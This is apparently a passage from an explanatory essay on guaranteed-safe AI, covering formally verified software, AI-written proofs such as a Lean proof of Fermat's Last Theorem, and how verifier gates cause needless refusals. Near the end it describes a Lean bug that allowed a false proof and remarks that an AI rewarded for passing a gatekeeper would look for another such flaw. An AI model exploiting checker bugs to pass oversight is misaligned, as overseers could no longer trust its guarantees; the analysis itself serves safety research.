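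Cybersecurity is also an unusually favourable test, because much of the relevant world is program code, which a verifier can read exactly. In a military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017, engineers built verified flight-control software for several vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. This is strong evidence that guarantees about software can hold up against determined attackers, but it doesn't show how well a verifier could assess an AI's plans for a hospital or an economy.

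### Do machine-written proofs change the forecast?

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was a good reason to doubt that guaranteed-safe AI would ever be practical. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years, or about one person-year for every 340 lines.

AI has changed this quickly. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* reports that the success rate of automatic verification on one kind of task rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When models had to write both a program and its proof, they succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures date from 2025. In 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater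 than 2. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years, but dozens of agents running Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher.

The labour of writing proofs is therefore a much weaker objection than it was. A gatekeeper that requires a proof with every plan no longer seems absurd, at least for plans that people can describe formally. When proofs take little work, an agent can also try many plans, which reduces refusals if the plans fail for different reasons.

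But a proof can only establish what is true of the models in the set. Take the earlier example with a tolerance of 1%, in which model B gives an action a 0.5% chance of harm and the much less probable model C gives it 30%. Suppose the designers have dropped model C, and a crude verifier can show only that the risk under model B is at most 2%, so the action fails. A better proof lowers the bound to 0.5%, and the action passes. If model C is still in the set, even a perfect proof gives a worst case of 30%, and the action fails. Better automated proof can tighten the bound for each model, but only evidence about the world can justify removing model C.

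The same distinction applies to classifiers. Better proofs could close the proof gap, but they could not certify an input for which an attack changes the classifier's answer. The Fermat result also doesn't show that AI could close the gap, because verifying a network is often hard due to the number of cases to check.

The Fermat project also began with an agreed statement of what to prove, which guaranteed-safe AI lacks. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. No library contains an agreed statement that an action does no unacceptable harm. Dickson had earlier accepted that AI would help with theorem proving but argued that many of the greatest challenges lie in modelling and specification.

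Ammann expects AI to help there as well. A modelling assistant could suggest parts of a world model, find surprising consequences and search the scientific literature for hypotheses, while people check the result. She would not let AI write the models unsupervised, since a mistaken or hostile AI could build errors into the guarantee. The assistant's help might reduce refusals if it led to better data or more accurate models. But a longer list of hypotheses could increase them, because the verifier would have to cover more possibilities.

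When proofs are easy to produce, it also becomes more important to know what the proof checker assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let the security company "prove" the theorem in a few lines. Given a request for a tiny piece of text at an enormous position, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, but its compiled code returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, and the false proof worked only because it also assumed that the compiler was correct. Lean can list this extra assumption when a proof uses it. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, so the bug does not affect it. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days, but an AI rewarded for passing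 a gatekeeper would have a reason to look for another.

### Direction, mechanism and magnitude

The direction of the effect carries over from image classification, at least for the best performance an agent can achieve. A gate that blocks everything it can't certify can only remove options, so it cannot raise that limit. Measured performance can still rise, as it did for CAROL on one simulated robot, because real agents perform far below the limit.

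Part of the mechanism also applies to guaranteed-safe AI. Any verifier that uses over-approximations will leave some safe actions unproved, and adding possibilities to the set it checks can only make approval harder. Certified training also damages a classifier, but guaranteed-safe AI would not automatically suffer similar damage. It would if developers trained the AI to pass the verifier's check, or if the world model relied on neural networks that themselves had to be certified.

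The size of the accuracy loss in image classification does not predict the size of the loss for guaranteed-safe AI. No formula converts 41 points of accuracy at 8/255, or 3 points at a small ℓ2 radius, into lost output from a power grid or a laboratory. The lost output depends on the set of world models, the alternatives open to the agent and the value of the fallback, and a classifier's accuracy measures none of these. Experiments with shields in reinforcement learning are more relevant because they measure lost reward, but even there the needless loss ranged from nothing in the crossroads environment to more than a third of the unshielded reward near the gravity well.
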